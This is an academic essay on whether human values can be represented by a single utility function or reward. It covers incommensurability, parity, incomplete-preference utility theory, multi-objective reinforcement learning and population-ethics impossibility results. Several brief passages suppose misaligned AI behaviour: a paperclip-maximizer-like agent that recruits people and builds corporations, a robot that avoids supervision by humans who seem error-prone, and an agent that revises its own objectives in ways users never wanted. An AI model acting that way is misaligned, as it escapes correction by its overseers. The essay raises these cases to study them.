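Defenders of preferences can reply that critics have attacked a crude version of the idea. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, so the term can include the nurse's sense of duty. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition goes further and replaces our present wants with idealized ones.

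Idealizing preferences corrects some errors. If the commuter who never noticed the shorter street learned about it, she would either take it or keep to the longer route because she likes the park. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models that treat people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. Such models allow for mistakes and give more weight to choices people made after longer deliberation.

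But more information need not improve a person's ends. Gabriel takes this point from David Hume, who held that full information and instrumental rationality (skill at choosing means to one's ends) are compatible with any ends. A man who enjoys humiliating his employees may know exactly how it feels to them, and may enjoy it for that reason. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant hold something like the view that a fully rational person would not have such ends, or would not devote his life to counting blades of grass. But this is a judgment about which ends are worthwhile, and these philosophers disagree about which ends reason requires.

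Edelman and colleagues find that subtler repairs require the same kind of judgment. Some welfare economists exclude choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction. Most people would also exclude a purchase made while drunk, but a decision made in grief or in love is harder to classify. No fact about the person's preferences determines which conditions distort them and which reveal something important. Deciding what counts as "full information" raises the same problem.

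Idealizing preferences is also difficult when a person's values change. Someone might take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, and end up with different values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that she need not be better informed or more rational after the change, so asking what she would want with more information does not tell us whether an AI should serve her earlier or later self.

A defender might accept that idealizing preferences relies on values, but reply that these are the person's own values, the ones she would endorse on reflection. That is reasonable, but it makes her preferences a result of her values rather than their foundation. Russell's broad use of "preferences" has a similar problem. If the word covers everything a person cares about, including her duties and ideals, it is hard to deny that an AI should respect her preferences, but her choices are then much weaker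 evidence of what those preferences are.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject even ideal preferences as the standard. They argue that an AI following humanity's extrapolated volition would tell a benevolent lie if idealized humanity approved of it. They would train AI systems to be competent, meaning good at solving the user's actual problem, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An assistant could draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial. They say these limits reflect people's aspirations better than feedback does, because users say they value honesty but reward systems that agree with them.

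Their "floor" is easier to check than extrapolated volition, because accuracy can be checked against facts and competence against outcomes. But it leaves out much of morality. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and they do not want AI to endorse this view. Yet physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and they measure competence against the user's own goal. An assistant could therefore be accurate, honest, lawful and competent while helping a parent physically punish a child. Ruling this out requires a further value, such as concern for the child.

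### Starting from values

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without saying which values to hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains the structure of sentences but not their content. One such restriction, from the 2024 work on human values, defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Acquiring wealth usually fails this test, because people want money for the sake of other things.

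Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues used this definition in a procedure called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviewed participants about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants had to say what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive. Asking for preferences might instead have divided people between "recommend an abortion" and "recommend keeping the baby", and asking for principles might have produced slogans.

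This can reveal agreement that a ranking would hide, but a grammar of this kind may not be neutral. A participant who believes that abortion is simply wrong might find that the interview recorded her concern for the girl but not her judgment that the act is wrong. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They do not think plain text solves the problem either. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" does not settle whether to supply them.

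Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain more formally how one person's values lead to choices, in three steps: evaluate, commensurate, decide. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. We can add a second foreign country and illustrative scores out of ten.

1. **Evaluate.** A separate procedure applies each value to each option. Home scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, the first foreign country 2 and 9, and the second foreign country 1 and 6.
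2. **Commensurate.** The would-be emigrant combines these scores into one ordering as far as she can. The first foreign country beats the second on both values, so it ranks higher. To rank it against home, she has to say how much freedom a given amount of security is worth. If she can, this step yields a ranking and perhaps her justification for it. If she can't, the pair stays unranked.
3. **Decide.** She picks an option that no other option beats. This excludes the second foreign country and allows either of the others, so she might stay home because she has a job there.

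A model that learned a single score from her choice would put home above the first foreign country. It might then treat her as valuing freedom more than security in her next decision. A system that used the three-step model could leave that trade-off open, since she never made it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can be adequate in narrower contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they weigh quality against cost or time against comfort.

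They offer the model as a description of human decisions, not as a design for AI, and they acknowledge that people often skip its steps out of habit. They also suggest drawing on what language models have learned about how people use words like "freedom" and "security", since choices alone may not be enough to infer what someone means by them.

A defender of utility functions can accept the first and last steps. If the middle step always produced a complete and transitive ranking that was the same in every context, the model would amount to an ordinal utility function that starts from values, and the objection to its input would no longer apply. The dispute would then be about whether people can always complete the middle step, and whether they should.

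## Options that cannot be ranked: incommensurability and the completeness axiom

In occupied France, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying at home with his mother, who depended on him. Even with a good idea of what he could contribute to the war and how miserable she would be without him, he found neither option better. To turn his values into one ranking, he needed to know how large a contribution to the war would make up for her misery. If that question has no answer, his values violate completeness, and no single utility function can represent them.

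### The small-improvement argument

The obvious reply is that he finds the two options equally good. To test this, suppose the Free French offer him a better post, in which he would contribute a little more, and he is still torn. The argument then goes:

1. Joining is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Joining with the better post is better than joining without it.
3. Joining with the better post is not better than staying.
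4. If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than joining would also be better than staying. The better post would then make joining better than staying, which contradicts step 3.
5. So joining is not better than staying, not worse, and not equally good.

A small improvement to one of two tied options breaks the tie. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar bills will take the one that comes with a penny. Likewise, if joining and staying both have a utility of 6, joining with the better post must have a utility above 6, and therefore above that of staying. Yet the student still can't decide after this small improvement, although a large one might settle the matter. If his joining would shorten the war by a year, he would probably go.

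The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version of the argument about preferences to the 1950s, when Savage hinted at it and Duncan Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known example, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave in 1986, someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and making the legal career slightly better doesn't settle the choice.

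### Why is he torn?

Steps 1 and 3 report how the case strikes us, and philosophers who agree that the student is torn disagree about the reason.

Raz accepted that the two options are incomparable and that the student has reason to choose either. He thought that refusing to compare some goods is part of valuing them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that people who see such companionship as comparable to money are not capable of it. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who accepted the offer would be acting against reason. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that Raz's view makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

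Chang thinks the options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must also be comparable to Michelangelo. Her critics reply that this may be a version of the heap paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them does.

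Broome thinks such cases are vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, "better than" may have borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that one option is better. We can illustrate his main argument with Raz's careers by comparing one legal career with a series of musical ones, from dismal to brilliant. Somewhere in the middle is a zone where neither law nor music seems better. If music in that zone is incommensurable with law, it is false that either is better. But the zone presumably has a blurred upper edge, where it is false that law is better and neither true nor false that music is. Broome holds that if it is false that law is better and not false that music is, then music is better. This principle rules out a blurred edge, so he concludes that the zone is one of vagueness rather than incommensurability. The argument depends on the principle,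 and other philosophers have produced many counterexamples to it. A simpler point in Broome's favor is that we already know words are vague, so we don't need a new relation between values to explain these cases.

According to a minority of philosophers, including Paul Forrester, one option may be better, or the two may tie, without anyone being able to tell. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Bryce Goodman, 2021) defends Chang's answer, which uses the example of a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet in which only taste matters. The chooser has sampled both and is the authority on what tastes good to her, but she may still find that neither tastes better, and that adding whipped cream to the pie doesn't make it taste better than the sorbet. This is a good reply if people know their own tastes exactly. The men who defended their choice of a photograph they had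 in fact rejected are a reason to doubt that people always do.

| Explanation | How the two options compare | Does one utility function survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (Forrester) | One is better or they tie, but we may not be able to tell | Yes, though we may not know its values |
| Vagueness (Broome) | It is indeterminate whether one is better or they tie | Only in blurred form, since many precise functions fit equally well |
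| Incomparability (Raz) | No positive relation holds | No |
| Parity (Chang) | A fourth relation holds | No, because two numbers can only be greater, smaller or equal |

If the explanation is ignorance, Russell's proposal needs no change, because there is a true function for the machine to learn. If it is vagueness, a machine that settles on one precise function represents the values as more exact than they are. The difference between incomparability and parity matters for whether the student's choice can be rational, since Chang thinks a rational choice needs some positive relation between the options. But it doesn't make the options easier to represent with a utility function. Goodman points out that pie with cream can be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet on a par with plain pie, although pie with cream is better than plain pie. If options on a par had equal scores, the two pies would have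 equal scores too.

### Replacing one function with several

Giving up completeness doesn't mean giving up mathematics. Robert Aumann began the search for an expected utility theorem without completeness in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved one. If preferences over lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, with continuity in a slightly stronger form, there is a set U of utility functions such that

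A is weakly preferred to B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every function in U.

If U contains just one function, this reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If the functions rank two options in opposite orders, the agent has a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

We can give Sartre's student two functions, one that puts his mother first and one that puts the war first.

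| Option | Mother-first function | War-first function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 4 |
| Join | 5 | 7 |
| Join with the better post | 6 | 8 |

The better post scores higher than plain joining on both functions, so he prefers it. Staying scores higher than joining on the mother-first function but lower on the war-first function, so he has no preference between them. He also has no preference between staying and the better post, because staying scores 8 against 6 on the mother-first function and 4 against 8 on the war-first function. These are the three judgments in the small-improvement argument, and no single function can produce them. He would leave for a post that scored 9 and 11, because it would score higher than staying on both functions.

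This differs from being unsure which function is right. Under Dewey's proposal, an AI that gave each function a 50% chance would average them. Staying and joining would then both score 6 and the better post 7, so the AI would send the student to war. Averaging also requires a common scale for the two functions, which caused trouble for the cleaning robot. The rule that every function must agree does not require one, since doubling all the war-first numbers changes none of the student's preferences.

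The rule does have a debatable consequence once chance is involved, which the philosopher Caspar Hare pointed out in 2010. Suppose a neighbor could also look in on the student's mother, which would raise staying to 9 and 5. He can now choose between two bets on a coin:

- **Bet X:** heads, he joins with the better post; tails, he stays and the neighbor helps.
- **Bet Y:** heads, he stays without the neighbor; tails, he joins without the better post.

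However the coin lands, he has no preference between the outcomes of X and Y. But X averages 7.5 on the mother-first function and 6.5 on the war-first function, while Y averages 6.5 and 5.5, so under the rule he prefers X. Hare agrees, because X guarantees an improved option. Others see no reason to prefer X when he wouldn't prefer its outcome to Y's however the coin lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus.

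### He has to do something

An economist who equates preferences with choices might object that whatever the student chose was what he preferred. But this makes completeness true by definition, so we learn nothing from it about his values. If he stays, we still don't know whether he would have left for a slightly better post, or whether he would make the same choice next week.

Sen's account of choice allows the student to act without ranking his options. Sen distinguished optimizing, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximizing, which in his sense only means choosing an option that isn't worse than any other. Neither of the student's options is at least as good as the other, so he can't optimize, but he can maximize by choosing either. A machine can likewise act on incomplete preferences, as long as it has some way to pick among the options that remain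 after it rules out the worse ones. Critics reply that a string of such picks could leave an agent worse off than it began, an objection related to the money-pump arguments.

A machine with a fixed way of picking may also appear to have complete preferences. If it always stays put when it can't rank the options, a single utility function that ranks staying put highest will fit those choices. So the objection is right that choices can fit a utility function even when the values behind them are incomplete.

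### Two mistakes and a hard limit

In a February 2025 talk at Oxford, reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang applied her theory to AI and described two mistakes in AI design. One is to pursue a value through a stand-in that isn't itself a value. A hiring algorithm might look for candidates whose CVs resemble those of current staff, and so mark down people from groups the firm has rarely hired. Chang thinks all such stand-ins fail over a wide enough range of circumstances.

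Chang calls the other mistake the trichotomy assumption, which Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes as the idea that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. Designers who want to hire people who are both productive and reliable assign a weight to each quality, then adjust the weights until they are satisfied with the results. Chang objects that any set of weights ranks every pair of candidates, including pairs that are on a par.

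Chang argues that people facing a hard choice can commit to one of the options. Someone who commits to philosophy over law gives herself a new reason to be a philosopher. People can also drift into an option without committing to it. A machine might predict which option a person would commit to, but Chang thinks it can't make the commitment for that person. She therefore wants machines to recognize hard choices and hand them over to people.

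Goodman draws a stronger conclusion, that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. A learning algorithm needs an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to one number. If some options are on a par, he argues, humans don't have anything like a reward function, so the function that inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer doesn't exist.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. He cites a survey that found more than twenty-one mathematical definitions of fairness, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive conditions can't in general hold together. So any designer has to give something up. But a conflict between definitions doesn't prove that they are on a par, because one might still be better than another for a given purpose. Goodman supports parity mainly by appealing to the idea that fairness is a concept people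 can dispute forever without error. Dubra and colleagues also showed that mathematics can represent unranked options, so parity rules out scoring options with a single number but not AI in general.

### Can a machine tell that a choice is hard?

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) agrees that current AI agents can't recognize hard choices but thinks Chang and Goodman argue for this badly. He writes that they don't engage closely enough with specific technologies and, in particular, ignore language models, which will readily agree that a choice is hard and explain why. He also thinks they fail to show why machines must recognize hard choices, given that ordinary software never has and few people mind. Finally, he objects to judging AI systems by a theory of how agents respond to reasons, because he thinks no AI system responds to reasons.

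Wang starts instead from how machines handle several objectives at once, usually by adding up weighted scores. A self-driving car gives each possible path a penalty that combines safety, comfort, progress and other terms, and takes the path with the lowest total. This method can't leave two paths unranked. The alternative is to keep the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on all objectives. But the front would include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because cake is better on the objective of eating cake, even though nobody finds that choice hard. It can also include two bundles of fruit between which a shopper is indifferent. So the front doesn't show which choices are hard, which Wang calls the identification problem.

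He gives three reasons to care about it. First, if no single set of weights is correct, designers have no correct function to align the system with, even if every expert agrees about the values. Second, people may distrust an agent that finds no choice hard, as we would distrust the student if he had left his mother without hesitation. Third, choices become unreliable evidence of preferences. If Wang picks Lisbon over Barcelona, he may prefer it, have picked it arbitrarily, or have talked himself into it, and a system that sees only his choice can't tell which.

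Wang admits that language models are an awkward case for him. He answers that a model that outputs that a choice is hard is predicting text, not weighing options of its own. That leaves open how well it predicts. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which two models compared bundles of goods using someone's stated preferences, which sometimes didn't determine an answer. In those cases their answers almost never indicated this, although they got every matching comparison with a definite answer right. The result supports Wang on one kind of task, but the test covered what models infer about another person's preferences, not whether they have gaps in their own.

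His proposed remedy is an ensemble of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers an option only if all the models rank it higher, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. A model that gives cost 55% of the weight ranks Lisbon higher, 6.65 to 6.35, and one that gives it 45% ranks Barcelona higher by the same margin. If a small discount raises Barcelona's cost score to 5.3, the models still rank the cities differently. If a larger discount raises it to 6, both models rank Barcelona higher.

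This is the Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok representation with a short list of functions. Wang hasn't built it and says it would probably be slower and more expensive. Designers would also have to choose which weights count as reasonable. If the range is too narrow, the agent will rarely treat a choice as hard, and if it is too wide, the agent will keep stopping to ask about choices that people find easy.

### What forced choices teach a learner

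Hard choices also affect the forced comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Benavoli and colleagues ask what a machine would learn from someone who is fully rational but has two utility functions. When she has to choose, she weighs the functions against each other, but the weight varies a little each time.

Suppose Sartre's student answers the same survey many times, and the weight on his mother-first function varies around one half. He picks staying over joining whenever the weight is above one half, so about 50% of the time. He picks the better post over staying whenever the weight is below two thirds, which might be 85% of the time. He always picks the better post over plain joining, because it scores one point higher on both functions. A machine designed to fit one utility function plus random mistakes will infer that he has fixed preferences and often fails to choose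 according to them.

Benavoli and colleagues derive how large these apparent mistakes are. For options x and y, the spread of the noise is proportional to

|[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] − [u₂(x) − u₂(y)]|.

This is |1 − 1| = 0 for the better post against plain joining, and |3 − (−3)| = 6 for staying against joining. So the person looks least rational where her values conflict. This matters for oversight because a robot that doesn't model its uncertainty avoids supervision by people who seem to make mistakes, and forced choices can make a rational person seem to make them.

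If she may answer that she can't compare the options, and is otherwise rational, deferring to her is never worse than the robot's alternatives. This guarantee is weaker than before because acting without her might not be worse either, and Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot then does nothing. Their derivation also assumes one account of how people make forced choices, though they argue that other accounts give similar results.

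A defender of single-function models could correctly say that noise explains the student's 50–50 split between staying and joining, but it doesn't explain the student's other choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means that staying and joining have the same score, so the better post should beat both equally often. The student picks it 85% of the time over one and every time over the other, and no set of scores fits both rates and the even split. Developers could see the misfit only if they repeated comparisons and included slightly improved options. With one rating per pair, it would look like ordinary noise.

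Evidence of this kind exists for language models, though not yet for the people who rate them. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), seven language models repeatedly compared things like city populations, jokes and moral dilemmas. No single utility function could explain their intransitive choices, however much noise it allowed for. A statistical model with several orderings also predicted new choices better than Bradley–Terry did.

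Letting raters declare a tie would help only partly. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes conflict within a person from indifference, but a rater might press "tie" both when two answers are nearly identical and when one is kind and the other frank. Wang doubts that ordinary raters could use a separate "incommensurable" button, because few people know the concept. Raters may not need one, because a developer could improve one of the answers slightly and ask again. An indifferent rater would now choose the improved answer, while a conflicted one might still be unable to choose. But a rater who doesn't know which answer is better could also be unable to choose, so this test can't separate conflict from ignorance, which is what Chang and Forrester disagree about.

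### May a machine settle it?

If neither of two options is worse, a machine that picks either one has not chosen wrongly, so one could accept Chang's account of parity and still let machines make hard choices. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer put a similar point to her, that misaligned AI would go wrong only in hard cases. She compared such an AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of these choices has to be bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted.

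This is a convincing reason for a person to make the important choices about her own life, but it doesn't show that the machine's choices are bad. It also doesn't apply to every choice. Few people would mind an assistant choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for them, and Wang thinks a coin toss is fine there, though Chang would find even that somewhat objectionable. Chang also says that scale makes the problem worse. An assistant that always chooses law over music for its users could influence thousands of careers without giving any one person bad advice.

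Handing every hard choice back to a person isn't practical either. Wang notes that a self-driving car that kept doing this would be useless and dangerous. People could instead make the hard choice in advance. He describes a study of how far donated livers should travel. Sending them farther is fairer to patients in different regions but takes time and money. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, discarded any that did worse than another policy on some measure and better on none, and let policymakers choose among the rest. The chosen policy then ranks patients automatically. This works for institutions, which can adopt a policy for many similar cases, but not for the student, who decides only once.

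A machine could also settle hard choices as people sometimes do, by deliberating until it has a preference. For Wang, this means the agent must change its own objectives, not just pick at random. He says no known technology does this the way people do, since systems that modify their rewards still work within a framework that humans designed. He calls this the resolution problem, and he isn't sure anyone should solve it. An agent that could revise its objectives might be easier to hold accountable than one that tosses a coin. But it might also revise them in ways its users never wanted, and Wang suspects that little would separate the two cases.

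## Many values on one scale: pluralism and the impossibility theorems

Sartre's student cared about two things, but that alone doesn't rule out representing his choice with a utility function. Isaiah Berlin, the political philosopher best known for value pluralism, counted liberty, equality and justice among the basic values that don't reduce to one, and thought that in some conflicts between such values we lose something important whichever we choose. The philosopher Michael Stocker defended pluralism by pointing to regret. Someone who rightly misses a concert to help a friend may still be sorry about the music. If the two evenings had differed only in how much of the same good they offered, it would be hard to see what she regretted, since she chose the one with more.

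Pluralism by itself doesn't rule out a utility function. This woman may value friendship and music separately and still know which of any two evenings she would rather have. If her rankings satisfy the axioms, a utility function represents them, even if there is no third good into which friendship and music both convert. A single value can also leave options unranked, if Chang is right about the pie and the sorbet, where only taste matters. A utility function fails when options are incommensurable, however many values are involved. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, reads Berlin as also holding that basic values have no common measure, and this further claim is what conflicts with completeness.

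### What fixed weights cannot choose

The simplest way to put several values on one scale is to give each a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose a council has three plans for one empty plot and scores each plan out of ten for housing and for green space.

| Plan | Housing | Green space | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
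| Park | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

No plan beats another on both housing and green space, so all three are on the Pareto front. If housing gets a weight of w and green space gets 1 − w, the flats score 10w, the park scores 10(1 − w), and the mixed plan always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so the flats or the park always scores at least 5. The mixed plan therefore never ranks first under any pair of weights, although a council that wants some of each could sensibly choose it. It does rank first if the two scores are multiplied.

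This proof rules out fixed exchange rates. With weights, a point of green space is worth the same amount of housing however much of either a plan already has. With the product, the rate depends on the plan. In a plan that scores 8 for housing and 2 for green space, a little more green space is worth about four times as much as the same gain in housing, while in the mixed plan the two are worth the same. But the product also gives each plan one number, so a council that ranks plans by it still has a utility function. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls the reliance on weighted sums the "scalar fallacy", but the name is misleading because the product is also a scalar (a single number).

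The case for the mixed plan also depends on there being only one plot. With ten plots, the council could build flats on five and parks on five, for totals of 50 and 50, while ten mixed plots would give 40 and 40. If the council cares only about citywide totals, it should never build the mixed plan.

A coin toss between the flats and the park averages 5 on each count. If the council multiplies the scores of each possible result and then averages the products, as in ordinary expected utility, the toss is worth 0 and the mixed plan scores higher. If it averages first and then multiplies, the toss is worth 25 and scores higher than the mixed plan, but this breaks the independence axiom. The council scores the flats and the park at 0 each, so it is indifferent between them. Independence then requires it to be indifferent between a certain park and the coin toss, yet it scores the park at 0 and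 the toss at 25.

### Is one reward enough?

In reinforcement learning, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities can all be understood as serving the maximization of a scalar reward. A squirrel that only minimizes hunger, for example, needs to recognize nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels. The program AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning or losing, learned openings and tactics that nobody had set as goals. The proposal differs from co-author Richard Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. But the paper also claimed that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and it treated learning with several objectives as a special case.

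Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations miss options like the mixed plan. They also argued that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list with one entry. A method that handles lists of rewards (vector rewards) therefore handles single rewards too, while a method built for one number can't handle a list. An agent that tracks its objectives separately can also adapt quickly when people's priorities change, because it has been learning about all of them. They cited animals as evidence, since evolution selects for reproduction alone but has produced creatures with separate drives for food, water and company. The strength of each drive depends on the animal's condition.

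Vamplew and colleagues also worried about safety. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects, and might learn to quarry, persuade people to help, or build a pebble-collecting corporation. Silver's group offered this as a route to general intelligence, but Vamplew's group thought it looked much like the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips.

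The two groups were partly answering different questions. A crude reward could be enough to produce intelligence and still describe human values very badly, and Vamplew and colleagues accepted that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation. Their evidence from animals is stronger against fixed weights than against utility functions, because a single utility function can take hunger as an input and value food accordingly.

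Later work identified the conditions under which a reward can express a goal. *Reward is enough* shares two authors, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, with *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the agent's latest step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) then showed that such a reward can express a goal exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, about time. Roughly, the fifth says that adding the same first step before two possible futures may weaken a preference between them but may not reverse it or create one.

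The council's product of housing and green space breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose it builds in two stages, each of which adds 4 points of either housing or green space. A stage of flats or a stage of garden alone is worth 0. After a first stage of flats, a garden brings the product to 4 × 4 = 16, while more flats leave it at 8 × 0 = 0. The reward for the garden has to depend on what is already there, so no Markov reward expresses the goal unless the agent's latest observation includes what it has built. Bowling and colleagues point out that the other four axioms alone guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history, namely the change in utility at each step, but an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. So a goal can have a utility function but no Markov reward, which is the kind standard training uses.

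*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which tasks with several objectives a scalar Markov reward can express, and finds that it can't express most of them. Vector rewards can express more, but Bowling and colleagues note that the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms, as the council did when it multiplied averages. Whether that counts against the goals or against the axioms depends on how binding the axioms are. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) only asks researchers to notice what the axioms exclude. Anyone who writes down a reward function has assumed completeness, and therefore that any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, can be compared.

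A vector of rewards still has to lead to an action. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), most multi-objective methods use a further function to turn the vector into one number, and if that function is linear, it is just a set of weights. Most older methods also needed someone to supply the vector. *LEMUR* (2026) is one attempt to learn it from human feedback. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each human value gets its own reward, which measures how well an action fits that value. This keeps justice and security separate, but it assumes that any two actions can be compared by how just they are.

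### A cycle in population ethics

Even a function with changing exchange rates should respect the judgments people are surest of. But ethicists have found sets of these judgments that cannot all be respected at once, and Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied these results to AI. One example is a program that allocates money and doctors' time. Its decisions affect how long people live, how well they live and how many children they have, so it compares populations whether or not its designers intend it to.

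The simplest result he discusses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and has four conditions, each with the proviso that other things are equal:

- **Quality.** Some population of equally and very well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
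- **Inequality aversion.** If a well-off group lives alongside a large enough badly-off group, it is at least as good for everyone to share one welfare level, even if that level is only a little above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

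To illustrate the conflict with numbers, let A be 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100, and suppose A is the population that the quality condition guarantees.

1. Raise these people to 101 and add a million people at 1. By dominance addition, the result, A+, is at least as good as A.
2. Put all 1,001,000 people at 2. By inequality aversion, this population, B, is at least as good as A+. (If a million people weren't enough for the condition to apply, we could have added more.)
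3. Raise everyone to 3. By egalitarian dominance, this population, Z, is better than B.

So Z is better than A. But lives at 3 have very low positive welfare, so by the quality condition A is at least as good as Z.

Any transitive ranking has to violate one of the conditions. Ranking populations by total welfare violates the quality condition, because Z, with a total of 3,003,000, ranks above A, with 100,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking by average welfare satisfies quality but violates dominance addition, because A+ averages only about 1.1 and so ranks below A. Worse, it can favor adding people in agony over adding people with good lives. Adding 1,000 people at 50 to A lowers the average to 75, while adding ten people at −100 lowers it only to about 98.

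Total welfare and average welfare are both utility functions over populations. The theorem shows that any such function has some implication that most people would find hard to accept, but it doesn't show that such a function can't exist. The conclusion in Eckersley's subtitle, "why your AGI should not have a utility function", requires the further premise that designers shouldn't choose which of these implications to accept.

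His alternative is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of populations unranked. If a condition requires a ranking of such a pair, the ordering neither satisfies nor contradicts it, and Eckersley calls the condition uncertainly satisfied. He proves that at least two of the conditions must be uncertain, because transitivity fills in any single gap. Suppose a system does not rank A against Z but keeps the other three comparisons. Since Z is better than B, B is at least as good as A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, transitivity makes Z better than A. The system therefore has to leave a second pair unranked, such as A+ and B.

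Eckersley proves a similar limit for a system that assigns probabilities to claims about which population is better. In every complete ranking, at least one of the four conditions fails, so their probabilities of failure add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition has a 25% or greater chance of failing. A system that was 90% sure of each condition would therefore have contradictory beliefs. For a cycle with n steps, at least one step has a probability of failure of 1/n or more.

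### Do written principles avoid the weighing?

Spizzirri makes a broader case against any fixed formal account of human values. He argues that facts about what people choose can't settle what they ought to value, and that AI systems change the world until the account no longer fits. He also argues from pluralism that if Berlin is right, a utility function has to weight the values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting rankings or leave some values out. His example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

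He grants that multi-objective methods are an improvement because they can keep several options open. But the system eventually has to act, and it can then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Asking a person every time isn't practical for a system that handles millions of cases. He concludes that these methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it".

Spizzirri makes the same complaint about principles written in plain language. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the revisions. Suppose the principles are to be helpful and harmless, and a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The answer could prevent an accident or help someone cause one. The two principles conflict here, and they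 don't settle which should take priority. The model comes out of training with some way of weighing them, which he thinks is worse than explicit weights because even the designers can't see it.

He is right that principles don't remove the weighing, but postponing it can be useful. When the question about cleaning products arrives, the system may know that the user has a toddler and has just spilled bleach, which nobody knew when the principles were written. Principles can also include rules about which of them takes priority in which cases. Spizzirri objects that people disagree about those rules too, so the choice of rules is arbitrary. But it isn't entirely arbitrary, because even if no exact weighting of safety against expression is correct, a weighting that would delete all criticism of a government to prevent one rude remark is plainly wrong. Dubra and colleagues' sets of utility functions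 can exclude such weightings without choosing among the rest.

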